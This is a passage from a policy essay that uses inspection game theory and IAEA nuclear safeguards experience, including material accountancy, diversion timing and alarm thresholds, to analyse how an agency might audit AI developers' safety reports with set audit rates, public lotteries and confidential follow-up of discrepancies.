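A law can fix the audit rate. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections and prescribe a public randomising device. A national legislature could do the same for safety reports. Some laws already fix a rate of 100%. India's data-protection rules require an annual independent audit of "significant fiduciaries", a category of organisations that handle personal data, and Illinois's compliance audits will also be annual. California's power to verify companies' claims is a weaker commitment, because an agency can choose not to use it.

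A statutory audit rate doesn't guarantee the quality of each audit. If an agency audits a third of reports as promised but detects only half of the violations in them, a developer gains 0.5 on average by violating. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly argues that, under the Indian rules, the length of the audit cycle matters less than the detection rate within it. An agency under pressure could meet its quota with shallow audits, so the law would also have to specify what an audit includes, such as access to the developer's original test records.

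Lawmakers could also give the agency a ring-fenced budget, which it may spend only on audits. This would change the agency's incentives even without a public promise. If it has already paid its auditors and can't move them to other work, skipping an audit saves it almost nothing. In the basic game, if skipping an audit saves the agency a tenth as much, the violation rate also falls to a tenth, from 20% to 2%. But the protection lasts only until lawmakers set the next budget, and years of clean audits could make the programme look wasteful.

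A public lottery would let developers check that the agency chose its targets at random. The agency could number the reports after the filing deadline and use the results of a lottery it doesn't run to choose which ones to audit. Wagner and Knoepfle consider public randomisation uncommon and rather complicated in practice. Public randomisation should be easier for an AI agency, which would have few reports to choose from and could hold one draw after each deadline.

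Wagner and Knoepfle explain that a regulator with many firms can inspect a fixed share of them and publish the results. Everyone can then see whether the regulator is carrying out the audits it promised, but no firm can predict its own turn. They cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose database covered more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the year to April 2021. The published counts should include audits that found no violations, because in Lukyanov's model the firm learns about the inspector's capacity from the fact that an audit took place, and a list of violations would leave those audits out.

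It is harder to tell whether an agency is following its audit rule in AI, because the industry has few leading developers. Wagner and Knoepfle expect the same difficulty with aircraft manufacturers such as Boeing. Suppose that six developers each file one report a year and the agency audits each with probability one-third. Even if the agency followed this rule, it would audit none of them in 9% of years, so one year without audits would be little evidence that it had broken its word. The agency could instead promise to audit exactly two of the six, chosen at random after all have filed. Each developer would still have a one-third chance of being audited, and everyone would notice a missing audit.

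The agency would have to wait for the last report before drawing its two targets. If it chose them as the reports arrived and had finished by June, developers filing later would know they would not be audited. In von Stengel's version with several periods, the inspectee likewise complies as long as the inspector has inspections left and violates once they run out.

It may also help to have one body choose the audit targets and another carry out the audits, so that the body ordering an audit doesn't bear its cost. Wagner and Knoepfle cite German banking supervision, where the European Central Bank or the federal regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out. An independent agency that did the whole job would face the same temptation to skip audits. Paying it per audit works only if the payment matches the real cost, since too little leaves a reason to skip audits and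 too much encourages unnecessary ones. The research reviewed in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* adds that a separately rewarded supervisor can restore commitment but creates an opportunity for collusion. That risk is obvious when developers choose and pay their auditors, as they do under the White House accord.

For an AI agency, the most practical combination is probably a number of audits set by law, a public draw after the filing deadline and a published record of every audit. These measures don't require a large industry or unusual technology. A legislature unwilling to fix the number in law could still require the agency to publish its record, so that people could at least see if the agency broke a promise.

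### Do the models presume guilt?

Arms-control officials dislike models in which a treaty member might cheat. Avenhaus replies that only the study of deviations can show that compliance is an equilibrium. He says this directly after solving a leadership game, where the reply is most persuasive because no developer violates, whereas a fifth do in the basic game. Under leadership, cheating is only an option that the developer considers and rejects.

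In Lukyanov's model, some firms comply whatever the inspector does, and the inspector doesn't know which kind it faces. Suppose that 90% of AI developers are like this and the remaining 10% respond to incentives. Without commitment, the inspector never audits, because even if all of the 10% violate, an audit saves only 0.1 on average and costs 0.2. They then all violate, and the inspector loses 0.15 per report. If it committed to auditing a third of reports, it would prevent every violation and lose 0.07 per report. In this example, commitment is worthwhile if more than about 4% of developers would cheat when nobody checked.

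A random draw also accuses nobody, since honest and dishonest developers have the same chance of selection. The announced rate does reveal something about the inspector's assumptions, though. With perfect detection, a rate of one-third is just enough to deter a developer whose gain from a false claim is half its loss from exposure, so developers could publicly dispute the inspector's estimate of that ratio. If the agency set different rates for different companies, it would tell the public which ones it thought had more to gain from lying, and the officials' objection would be harder to answer.

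## Material accountancy as a game against a diverter

In the models so far, an audit exposes a violation with a fixed probability. At a nuclear plant, the probability depends on how much material the operator takes and over what period, so the operator has some control over its risk of detection. Plants that handle plutonium as powder or liquid pose the hardest problem, because an inspector can count fuel rods but has to measure the contents of a tank, and no measurement is exact.

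### The material balance

Plutonium that enters a closed section of a plant either stays there or leaves. An inspector can therefore look for a diversion without seeing it happen, which may be impossible for a safety report if nothing in it has to add up. At the end of each accounting period, the operator measures what is in the section and works out

MUF = opening inventory + net flow − closing inventory.

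MUF stands for material unaccounted for. The net flow is what came in minus what went out. Suppose a section of a plant opened the month with 300 kg of plutonium, received 620 kg and shipped 600 kg. The net flow is 20 kg, so the books show 320 kg. If the operator finds only 314 kg, MUF is 6 kg.

An honest operator would almost never get a MUF of exactly zero, because measurements contain errors. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, treat each measured quantity as the true amount plus a random error. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard errors) add up, even though the formula subtracts the closing inventory. With a standard error of about 2.45 kg for each inventory and 2 kg for the net flow, the variance of MUF is 6 + 4 + 6 = 16, so its standard error is 4 kg. A MUF of 6 kg would therefore not be very surprising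 from an honest operator.

Plutonium powder also settles in the cracks and pores of the equipment, where the operator can't easily measure it. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes this problem at a fuel plant at Tokai-mura in Japan, where MUF had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator's instrument for measuring plutonium inside the equipment had an uncertainty of about 15%, which on 69 kg is more than 10 kg. Even if all of the missing plutonium was stuck, the IAEA could not rule out that 8 kg, a significant quantity, had been diverted. The operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning out and replacing the equipment, and announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg.

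The balance also depends on accurate figures. An operator that takes 8 kg and overstates its shipments by 8 kg brings MUF back to zero, so the IAEA checks some of the operator's figures with its own measurements. The operator could instead leave the records alone and hope that the shortfall passes for measurement error. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms calls this way of concealing a diversion "diversion into MUF", and it is the method that Avenhaus and Zamir analyse.

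### How much the test can detect

The inspector raises an alarm if MUF exceeds a threshold. When the operator is honest, MUF varies around zero with standard error σ. After a diversion of μ kilograms it varies around μ instead. If the inspector accepts a false-alarm probability of 5%, the threshold is 1.645σ, because a normally distributed error exceeds that value 5% of the time. The detection probability is then

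1−β = Φ(μ/σ − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In the example the threshold is 6.6 kg, so a MUF of 6 kg raises no alarm. If the operator diverts 8 kg, which is twice the standard error, the detection probability is Φ(0.355), or about 64%.

| Amount diverted | In standard errors | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0 | 5% |
| 4 kg | 1 | 26% |
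| 8 kg | 2 | 64% |
| 12 kg | 3 | 91% |
| 13.2 kg | 3.29 | 95% |

The 3.29 in the last row is twice 1.645. The threshold must be 1.645 standard errors above zero so that honest operators rarely cross it, and the diversion must be another 1.645 standard errors above the threshold so that MUF rarely falls below it.

A lower threshold would catch more diversions but raise more false alarms, and the best compromise depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The rest of the argument treats the 5% as fixed and addresses only how an operator who knows about the test should take the material.

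### Spreading the diversion over time

The operator can take 8 kg at once, which the IAEA calls abrupt diversion, or in small amounts over months, which it calls protracted diversion. With monthly balances, the inspector examines a series of MUF values that are not independent. If the plant measures its January closing inventory 3 kg too high, January's MUF is 3 kg too low. February's opening inventory is the same wrong figure, so February's MUF is 3 kg too high.

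Avenhaus and Zamir assume that the operator wants a fixed critical amount of material, since less is worthless to it and more adds nothing. Before the first period, the operator decides how much to take in each period. The inspector can choose any statistical test whose probability of a false alarm over the whole series stays at or below the agreed level. The inspector tries to maximize the probability of detection and the operator tries to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum.

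In equilibrium, the inspector adds up all the MUF values and compares the total with a single threshold. This is the CUMUF (cumulative MUF) test. Each intermediate inventory enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the total equals the MUF from a single balance over the whole period.

The operator's best plan also has a simple form:

share taken in a period = covariance of that period's MUF with the total MUF / variance of the total MUF.

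In other words, the operator takes most when the errors add most to the uncertainty of the total.

Neither side can improve on this. The CUMUF test depends only on the total diverted, so the operator can't lower the risk of detection by changing the timetable. For the inspector, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best test against any one known plan. When the errors are normally distributed, this test is a weighted sum of the MUF values, with weights that depend on the plan. The operator's plan makes all the weights equal, so the inspector's best reply is the plain sum, which is CUMUF.

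In the example plant, the chance of detecting a diversion depends heavily on the choice of test. Each monthly MUF has a variance of 16, and the inventory shared by the two months gives their MUFs a covariance of −6. The two-month total therefore has a variance of 16 + 16 − 12 = 20 and a standard error of 4.5 kg. If the operator takes 4 kg each month, the CUMUF test detects the diversion 56% of the time. Testing each month separately, with a false-alarm rate of 2.5% a month, would detect it only 33% of the time. If the operator instead took all 8 kg in the first month, and the inspector knew to test for a loss in that month, the best test would detect it 70% of the time.

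Over a full year, the standard error of the total grows to 7.7 kg and the detection probability falls to 27%. The operator plans to take 1.3 kg in the first month, 1.3 kg in the last, and about half a kilogram in each month between. Diversion is easier to hide in the first and last months because the errors in the year's opening and closing inventories don't cancel out.

The CUMUF test gives the inspector a 27% probability of detection whether the plant takes inventory every month or only once a year, and no other test can guarantee more. More frequent inventories don't help because the operator is assumed to fit its diversion plan to the measurement errors. A less careful diverter might take 8 kg in one go and leave a visible jump in a single month's balance, which a test designed to look for jumps would be more likely to detect than CUMUF.

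To check that this answer doesn't depend on fixing the test at the end of the year, Avenhaus and Zamir also solve a two-period game in which the inspector may raise an alarm after the first period. In equilibrium the inspector never does, because waiting brings more data and an early alarm is assumed to have no extra value. When the measurement errors are independent, this equilibrium is also the only one in which the operator doesn't divert for certain. The assumption that timing doesn't matter is much harder to defend.

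### Early alarms and abandoned diversions

The IAEA estimates that a state could turn pure plutonium compounds into the metal parts of a weapon within one to three weeks. Its inspection goal for a plant has therefore had two components. The quantity component requires enough checking to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity or more over the accounting period. The timeliness component requires periodic checks through the year for an abrupt diversion of that size. Lyman gives the goal as detecting the loss of 8 kg within one month for plutonium that has left the spent fuel. The goal is three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and one year for low enriched uranium, where the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235.

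*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that a group of outside experts that advises the IAEA recommended a detection probability of at least 90 to 95%, with a false alarm probability below 5%. Detecting an 8 kg diversion this reliably from a single balance requires a standard error of no more than about 2.7 kg.

Avenhaus and Zamir bring time into their two-period game in two ways. The inspector suffers an extra loss for material that the operator took in the first period, in proportion to the amount. The operator, having seen the first MUF, can give up instead of taking the rest. The game then runs as follows:

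1. The operator takes some amount, possibly nothing, in the first period.
2. Both sides see the first MUF, and the inspector either raises an alarm or continues.
3. If there is no alarm, the operator either takes the rest or retreats.
4. Both sides see the second MUF, and the inspector decides again.

Both sides use thresholds. The inspector raises an early alarm if the first MUF is high enough. Otherwise it continues to the second period, where it tolerates a smaller MUF if the first was higher. The operator completes the diversion after a low first MUF and retreats after a high one. If it has already taken more material, it will continue at a higher first MUF.

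The full equations have no simple solution, so Avenhaus and Zamir numerically compute equilibria in which a dishonest operator has a single plan. They strongly suspect that the equilibrium takes this form but do not prove it. The table shows three of their solutions. An undetected diversion gives the operator a payoff of 1 and the inspector −1, while an alarm gives the operator −2 and the inspector −0.8. The thresholds are multiples of the critical amount, which in these examples also equals the standard error of each period's MUF.

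| Inspector's extra loss if the whole amount goes early | Threshold for an early alarm | Share taken in first period | False alarms | Diversions detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 50% | 8.0% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 44% | 8.5% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 32% | 10.6% | 40% |

As early detection becomes more valuable, the inspector raises early alarms more readily and the operator leaves more of the diversion until later. These adjustments nearly offset each other, so the detection probability hardly changes, but the inspector raises somewhat more false alarms.

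In this equilibrium the operator also never uses its option to retreat, because the MUF at which it would give up is the same MUF at which the inspector raises the alarm and the game ends. The option might matter more in reality, because an operator that stops halfway keeps the material it has taken. That material is worthless in the model but would be a useful start for another attempt. CNIC's *Data*, published by a Japanese campaign group, makes the related point that yearly MUFs below one significant quantity can add up to more than one over several years.

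In the solutions above, the operator diverts about 60% of the time. We can infer little about real states from this, because the solutions assume that the inspector loses almost as much from an alarm as from a missed diversion. In another set of solutions, where the operator loses 1.2 from an alarm, cutting the inspector's own loss from 0.8 to 0.1 reduces the probability of a diversion from 70% to 6%, while the false-alarm and detection probabilities barely change. As in the basic game, violations are common because the inspector is reluctant to act.

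Heavier penalties leave the violation rate unchanged in the basic game, but here they can reduce both diversions and the inspector's chance of detecting them. If the operator's loss from an alarm rises from 2 to 6, with the smallest extra loss for early diversion, diversions fall from 61% to 41%. But a weaker test is now enough to remove the operator's gain, so the inspector tolerates higher balances and detects only 16% of diversions instead of 39%. The probability that a diversion takes place and escapes detection falls only from 37% to 35%. Part of the fall in diversions comes from the model's assumption that an honest operator loses as much from a false alarm as a diverter loses from a true one.

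Avenhaus and Zamir point out that public commitment works here as it does for audits, so an inspector who announces a test and keeps to it prevents diversion.

### Plants too large for the 8 kg goal

All of this assumes that the measurement error is about the size of the diversion. At the largest plutonium plants it is many times greater. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out the consequences for a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, summarises the calculation, which uses the IAEA's own formula for the smallest loss that accounting can be expected to reveal:

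E = 3.29 × relative measurement error × plutonium throughput between inventories.

The 3.29 comes from the earlier table, for a 95% chance of detection with 5% false alarms. For a plant like Japan's Rokkasho, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, Miller assumed a measurement error of 1% and one inventory a year, and calculated a minimum detectable loss of 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

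The formula does give 246 kg if the plant handles about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year, which is a little under 1% of the fuel by weight. One standard error is then about 75 kg, and the alarm threshold is 123 kg. Lyman slightly overstates the result in writing that a diversion must exceed 246 kg before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that it had happened, because smaller losses would also raise an alarm some of the time. Kuperman and colleagues write, more accurately, that the chance of detecting smaller losses is below 95%. By the same formula, an operator who took 8 kg, or one significant quantity, would set off an alarm 6.2% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest operator.

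The 1% matters a great deal. Applying it to the whole year's throughput suits errors that repeat from batch to batch, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument, since independent errors in hundreds of batches would partly cancel. It was the IAEA's figure for reprocessing plants when Miller wrote, and Kuperman and colleagues report that it was still 1% in 2001. Both accounts of Miller's work come from Lyman or his co-authors, who are critics of the plutonium industry, but the IAEA also acknowledged that it could not meet the 8 kg goal at such plants. For a time it used a looser standard, the accountancy verification goal, which was set at what measurement could realistically achieve. Lyman writes that the revised criteria of 1991 no longer mentioned this standard. He allows that some people saw its removal as a tightening of the rules, but thinks it could also have hidden how poor the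 accounting was.

The obvious remedy is to do the accounting more often. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator draws up balances every few days or weeks from measurements of material still in the process. The idea is older than Miller's paper. According to PNNL, an American national laboratory, a US programme to help the IAEA with the Tokai reprocessing plant recommended it, along with continuous monitoring of solutions in tanks. Miller calculated that weekly balances could reveal an abrupt diversion of 8 kg. This is plausible, because a plant the size of Rokkasho handles only about 144 kg of plutonium in a week, and 1% of that is 1.4 kg. But a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so the operator has to estimate much of the material while it is still in the pipes, and the result depends on those estimates.

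Weekly balances help the inspector notice a sudden loss sooner, which serves the IAEA's timeliness goal more than its quantity goal. Kuperman and colleagues present them as a way to catch slow diversions too, but Avenhaus and Zamir's result gives reason to doubt this. An operator that needs 8 kg in a year can take 150 grams a week, about a tenth of the weekly error. If it fits its diversion plan to the errors, the extra inventories do not raise the chance of detecting the total.

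Even a sudden loss can go unnoticed if nobody acts on the data. In 2001 the operator of Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant and European safeguards officials described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational. In 2005 the public learned that a broken pipe inside the plant had leaked about 190 kg of plutonium in solution. The loss attracted no attention for eight months, although nobody was trying to hide it. The plant's safeguards department gave the first warning, before any safety instrument did, when it found an odd difference between the plutonium expected in the spent fuel and the amount measured at the plant. In its own review, the operator said that its accounting system was not designed to track material closer to real time.

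The IAEA also relies more on seals and cameras than it once did. A seal on a tank of plutonium solution can reveal an unauthorised withdrawal of any size, so measurement error doesn't limit seals the way it limits material accountancy. Kuperman and colleagues consider these devices a useful supplement, but a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for seals and cameras to cover.

The Additional Protocol of 1997 offers another way around the problem. A state that diverts plutonium has to turn it into weapon parts somewhere, probably at an undeclared site. If inspectors could be confident of finding such a site, they would need less precision at the declared plants. In states where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared activity, it may reduce the checks at certain declared facilities. Kuperman and colleagues object that this depends on finding every secret site, and on the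 state not sending the material abroad. Lyman adds that the IAEA's director of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee the discovery of all undeclared activity. Searching for secret sites is still worthwhile, but if the search can fail, it is a weak reason to relax the accounting.

A chance of detection well below 95% can be enough to deter diversion. In the basic game's example, a one-third chance kept a developer honest, and it would also deter a plant operator if false alarms did the operator no harm. At a plant with a standard error of 75 kg, an annual balance has at least a one-third chance of detecting a diversion only if the operator takes about 91 kg or more, which is about 11 significant quantities. An operator with more to lose would divert less. One that would accept no more than a 10% chance of an alarm, twice the chance an honest operator faces, could still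 take 27 kg a year.

Without the accounts, the same operator could take tonnes. Material accountancy makes large diversions too risky, which limits a strategic operator to the amount that measurement errors can hide. More precise instruments reduce that amount, but at a plant this size the standard error would have to fall from 75 kg to less than 3 kg before inspectors could detect the loss of a bomb's worth with the reliability the IAEA's advisers wanted.

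## False-alarm costs and the choice of alarm threshold

An inspector who raises an alarm whenever a plutonium balance exceeds 1.645 standard errors will suspect one honest operator in twenty. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm a false alarm does. The inspector wastes time and loses some credibility, and the honest operator has to show that it did nothing wrong, which can be as expensive as the clean-out at Tokai-mura. An auditor of safety reports could also raise a false alarm by repeating a developer's test, getting a worse result by chance and concluding that the developer had lied.

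Avenhaus adds false alarms to the basic game. Each inspection of an honest inspectee raises an alarm with probability α, in which case the inspector loses e and the inspectee loses f. He assumes that e is smaller than a, so a false alarm is less bad for the inspector than a detected violation. He also assumes that f is smaller than b, so an alarm hurts an innocent inspectee less than a guilty one. This makes sense only if somebody establishes the truth after the alarm. Avenhaus and Zamir acknowledge that their model of plutonium accounts relies on such a check.

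### Cheating when inspections are free

In Avenhaus's version of the game without false alarms, inspections cost nothing, so a reliable enough test keeps every inspectee honest. False alarms remove this result, because an inspection of an honest inspectee now has a price:

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | Inspector −eα, inspectee −fα | Inspector −a(1−β) − cβ, inspectee −b(1−β) + dβ |
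| Inspector does not inspect | Inspector 0, inspectee 0 | Inspector −c, inspectee d |

If every inspectee complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, and the inspector would do better not to inspect. Inspectees could then gain d by violating, so full compliance is not an equilibrium, however good the test is.

As in the basic game, the violation rate q has to leave the inspector indifferent. An inspection now costs eα on average if the inspectee is honest and saves (c−a)(1−β) if it has violated, so

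q = eα / (eα + (c−a)(1−β)).

Suppose that a = 0.5 and c = 1.5, as before, and that the test has a false-alarm probability of 5% and detects 64% of violations. If a false alarm costs the inspector 0.3, inspectees violate 2.3% of the time. If it costs 2, which is more than Avenhaus allows, they violate 13.5% of the time, because the higher cost makes the inspector more reluctant to inspect.

The effect is smaller when inspections are already expensive. If each one also costs w = 0.2, the numerator becomes w + eα, and the violation rate is 31% with harmless false alarms, 33% with e = 0.3 and 41% with e = 2. The inspectee's cost f only raises the inspection rate slightly here, since a false alarm makes honesty a little less attractive.

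Even when the law requires an inspection every time, there is still no equilibrium in which the operator always complies, as long as the inspector decides what counts as an alarm. Avenhaus and Zamir analyse an inspector who always sees the data and chooses only whether to raise an alarm. If the inspector were sure that the operator was honest, they would put any large balance down to measurement error and never raise an alarm, so the operator could divert material safely. An agency that audited every safety report could fail in the same way, by treating each discrepancy as noise.

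### Announcing the alarm threshold

Avenhaus then changes the game so that the inspector always inspects, chooses the false-alarm probability α and credibly announces it. A higher α means a lower alarm threshold.

An honest inspectee now expects to lose fα, while one that violates expects −b(1−β) + dβ. The smallest α that deters is the one that makes these equal:

−fα = −b(1−β) + dβ.

Rearranging gives the detection probability that the inspector needs:

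1−β = (d + fα) / (b + d).

Without false alarms, the requirement was d/(b + d). The extra fα is needed because the inspector has to make cheating worse than being honest and sometimes falsely accused.

To find α, we need to know how the test trades false alarms against detections. Suppose we use the normal test from material accountancy, the violation is two standard errors in size, and f = 0.1. With a threshold of t standard errors, an honest inspectee sets off an alarm with probability Φ(−t) and a violator with probability Φ(2−t).

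If b = d = 1, the test has to detect slightly more than half of violations. A threshold of two standard errors is enough, because a violation of two standard errors raises the average result to the threshold, and measurement error then puts the result above it half the time. An honest inspectee's result exceeds the threshold about 2.3% of the time.

If the violation is instead worth 9 and the loss from detection is still 1, the test has to detect 90% of violations, so the threshold must fall to 0.7 standard errors. An honest inspectee exceeds that 24% of the time.

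| Loss b | Gain d | Detection needed | Threshold, in standard errors | Honest inspectees accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 2.4 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 1.6 | 5.9% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 1.2 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 0.7 | 24% |

The instruments and the size of the violation are the same in every row. When the penalty is small compared with the gain from violating, the inspector has to use a test that raises alarms more readily, so more honest inspectees are falsely accused. If the agency tests six honest developers once each year, the chance that it wrongly accuses at least one of them that year is 13% in the second row and 81% in the last.

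A legislature could cut the false-alarm probability needed for deterrence from 24% to 2.3% by raising the inspectee's loss from 1 to 9. If the loss stayed at 1 but better measurement shrank the standard error by a third, the same violation would be three standard errors in size, and a false-alarm probability of 4.3% would be enough to deter it.

The harm a false accusation does to the inspectee matters more when alarms are frequent. If a false accusation hurt as much as a true one (f = 1), the smallest α that deters cheating would rise from 24% to 30% in the last row but only from 2.3% to 2.4% in the second. The inspector has to accuse more honest inspectees because honesty protects them less from that harm.

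Avenhaus shows that the inspector does best at exactly the α that leaves the inspectee indifferent, as with an announced audit rate. In the last row with e = 0.3, a slightly lower α raises the inspector's loss from 0.07 to 0.60. Setting α slightly too high is again safer than setting it too low, but here it also harms honest inspectees, who face more false alarms.

In Avenhaus and Zamir's game, the inspector does not commit to a threshold in advance. It chooses the same threshold it would have announced, but the operator sometimes violates. With e = 0.3 and c − a = 1, their payoffs imply a violation rate of about 4% when b = d = 1 and about 35% when d = 9.

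The difference comes from how much the inspector gains by lowering the alarm threshold slightly. At a threshold of two standard errors, accepting one more false alarm per hundred honest inspectees catches about seven more of every hundred violators. At 0.7 standard errors, it catches about one more in every two hundred. An inspector who is free to choose will set the threshold that low only if it expects a great many violations.

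### Unannounced inspections

False alarms matter much less in a model of visits during the year. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, studied a nuclear plant that receives two unannounced visits before the annual inventory, which is certain to expose any violation. The operator gains d for each year that a violation stays hidden, loses b when the inspector finds it, and loses f for each false alarm.

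If a visit detects half of violations and there are no false alarms, the operator complies when the penalty b is at least 0.5d. False alarms raise this minimum in proportion to αf/d. In the paper's numerical example, αf/d is 0.1 and the formula gives a minimum penalty of 0.625d, though the paper prints 0.575. The best dates for the two visits also move earlier, from the ends of the third and sixth months to about 2 and 4.5 months into the year.

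But an αf/d of 0.1 is very large, because the model requires f to be smaller than d, so α would have to exceed 10%. If the false-alarm probability is 5% and a false alarm costs the operator a tenth of its yearly gain, αf/d is 0.005. The minimum penalty then rises only to 0.506d, and each visit moves by about two days. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that inspectors may ignore false alarms when they plan their visits, even though clearing them up takes work.

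The 2011 finding is about when to inspect and doesn't contradict the threshold results. The two visits take place by agreement, so the inspector can't avoid false alarms by staying away, and α is fixed. False alarms affect the decision when the inspector can choose how often to inspect or where to set the threshold.

### How the IAEA treats an anomaly

The IAEA's false-alarm probability came from numerical goals that its advisers proposed in 1977, not from a game-theoretic model. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA and its advisers both treated these goals as provisional guidelines rather than requirements. Tempus, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote in *Progress in safeguards* that such values can't follow from physics alone and rest on "technical-political judgement". For the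 violation of two standard errors above, a false-alarm probability of 5% would deter an inspectee whose gain is up to about 1.75 times its loss.

The IAEA responds to an alarm by starting an inquiry. In its glossary, the IAEA (2022) treats a significant difference between an inspector's measurement and the operator's figure as a sign of possible diversion that requires further investigation. If traces of nuclear material at a site don't fit the declared activities, the agency raises the matter with the state.

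According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency must address any anomalies, questions and inconsistencies before it reaches its yearly conclusion about a state. It must also have judged whether anything it found amounts to a safeguards concern.

The agency can also reach verdicts between clearing a state and accusing it. Where an Additional Protocol is in force and the agency has found nothing wrong, it can conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If it is still evaluating whether the state has undeclared material, it limits the conclusion to declared material. It can also say that it doesn't know. In 1983, according to Tempus, the agency could not verify two power plants adequately for part of the year. It reported this, and the states concerned agreed to technical measures that restored verification.

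Most safeguards anomalies have innocent causes. In 1983 the agency inspected 520 installations and found more than 420 discrepancies or anomalies, most of them minor, or about one for every four inspections. Tempus writes that the agency explained all but one satisfactorily and was still investigating that one. Schuricht and Larrimore, in *Safeguarding nuclear fuel cycle facilities*, give totals of 150 to 420 a year for 1980 to 1987 and say the agency resolved several hundred each year. A report from an American national laboratory, *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, likewise says that anomalies normally have innocent causes and that the agency's follow-up is meant to find out which ones matter.

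These figures are forty years old, and they come from the agency, which judged its own explanations. They also count discrepancies, a broader category than statistical alarms, so the totals can't be compared with the 5% false-alarm rate. Still, the theory predicts this pattern. If one inspectee in a hundred cheats, and the test detects 64% of violations with 5% false alarms, only 11% of alarms are true. If the announced threshold deters everyone, all alarms are false. A record of innocent anomalies is therefore equally consistent with a successful deterrent and with a test whose alarms skilled cheats know how to explain away.

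### What a mistaken finding would cost in AI

A public statement that a developer had misreported a dangerous capability would do damage before anyone could check it. Customers might suspend contracts, and regulators elsewhere might open inquiries. Because New York lets developers publish transparency reports as late as the day of deployment, a finding would often concern a model already in use. The developer might also have to withdraw the model while arguing its case, and a correction months later would not restore the lost sales.

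The agency would suffer as well. It could face a lawsuit, and developers would have good reason to resist its next request for records. Legislators who opposed the agency would cite the error for years. Avenhaus assumes that the inspector loses less from a false alarm than from a caught violation, but an AI agency might well prefer the caught violation, since exposing one shows that the agency is useful. When d = 9 and b = 1, with a and c as before, an agency whose loss from a false accusation exceeded about 2.5 would rather let every developer violate than announce the 24% threshold.

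Each error matters more when there are only a few leading developers. The IAEA could find 420 anomalies among 520 installations, explain them and still have a large record of sound judgements. An agency that audits two of six developers a year has almost no record. One mistaken finding would discredit half of that year's audits, and the wrongly accused company would bring its lawyers the following year.

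Each report also contains many claims, and checking more of them raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the agency checks ten claims in each of two honest reports a year, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in the year is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

With a one-step procedure, the agency could bring that down to 10% by setting α at about 0.5% per claim. But its chance of detecting a misstatement two standard errors in size would then fall from 64% to 29%. Even a developer who knew that the agency would check the false claim would be deterred only if its gain were less than about 40% of its loss.

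### A confidential second look

The way out is to separate the alarm from the accusation. *Inspector Leadership* observes that avoiding false alarms is in the interest of both players, so an inspector and an honest inspectee can cooperate on this even though their interests clash elsewhere. An agency could set a low threshold for asking questions in private and a high one for saying anything in public:

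1. The agency checks a claim and finds a discrepancy.
2. It secures the original test records, then asks the developer in confidence for an explanation.
3. Staff who did not make the original check repeat the test or examine the records.
4. If the discrepancy remains, the developer sees a draft of the finding and can reply.
5. The agency publishes the finding together with the reply.

Return to the hardest case, where d = 9 and b = 1. Suppose that the follow-up confirms 99% of real violations and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, and that a private question costs an honest developer nothing. The threshold for asking can then be about 0.66 standard errors:

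| | Accusation at the first alarm | Confidential follow-up first |
|---|---|---|
| Honest developers questioned in private | None | 25% |
| Honest developers accused in public | 24% | 1.3% |
| Violators accused in public | 90% | 90% |

Deterrence stays the same, and public false accusations fall by about 95%. Ignoring any burden from private questions is harmless, since a violator faces them 91% of the time and an honest developer 25% of the time.

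The follow-up lowers e as well as f. A private question that turns up no violation takes a few days of staff time and does little damage to the agency's credibility, so the agency has less reason to ignore warning signs when violations are rare. In the earlier formula for an agency that makes no public commitment, cutting e from 2 to 0.1 lowers the violation rate from 13.5% to 0.8%.

Deterrence depends on how hard the follow-up is to fool. In this example the whole procedure has to expose at least 90% of violations, so a follow-up that missed more than a tenth of them could not deter, however many questions the agency asked beforehand. If b = d = 1 instead, the procedure has to expose only about half of violations, and a mediocre follow-up would be enough. A private inquiry also gives a dishonest developer time to prepare a story, so the agency should have the records before it asks.

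When a developer receives a question about one claim, it also learns something about which claims the agency chose to check. Similarly, in *Imperfect inspection games over time (2002)*, the operator learns of an inspection only if the inspector raises a false alarm. Revealing the choice of claims does little harm if the agency asks only after the report is filed, because the developer can no longer move the falsehood.

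Confidentiality could also let an agency bury awkward cases. A deadline would help. If the developer had not supplied the records by then, the agency would state publicly that it could not verify the claim. Such a statement is milder than an accusation, as it was for the two power plants in 1983, and it removes the reward for stalling. The agency could also publish how many discrepancies it found and how it resolved them, as the IAEA did in the 1980s. With six developers, though, a yearly total of one or two would lead people to guess which company was involved, so the agency might have to publish totals covering several years.

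## Sampling the claims in a safety report

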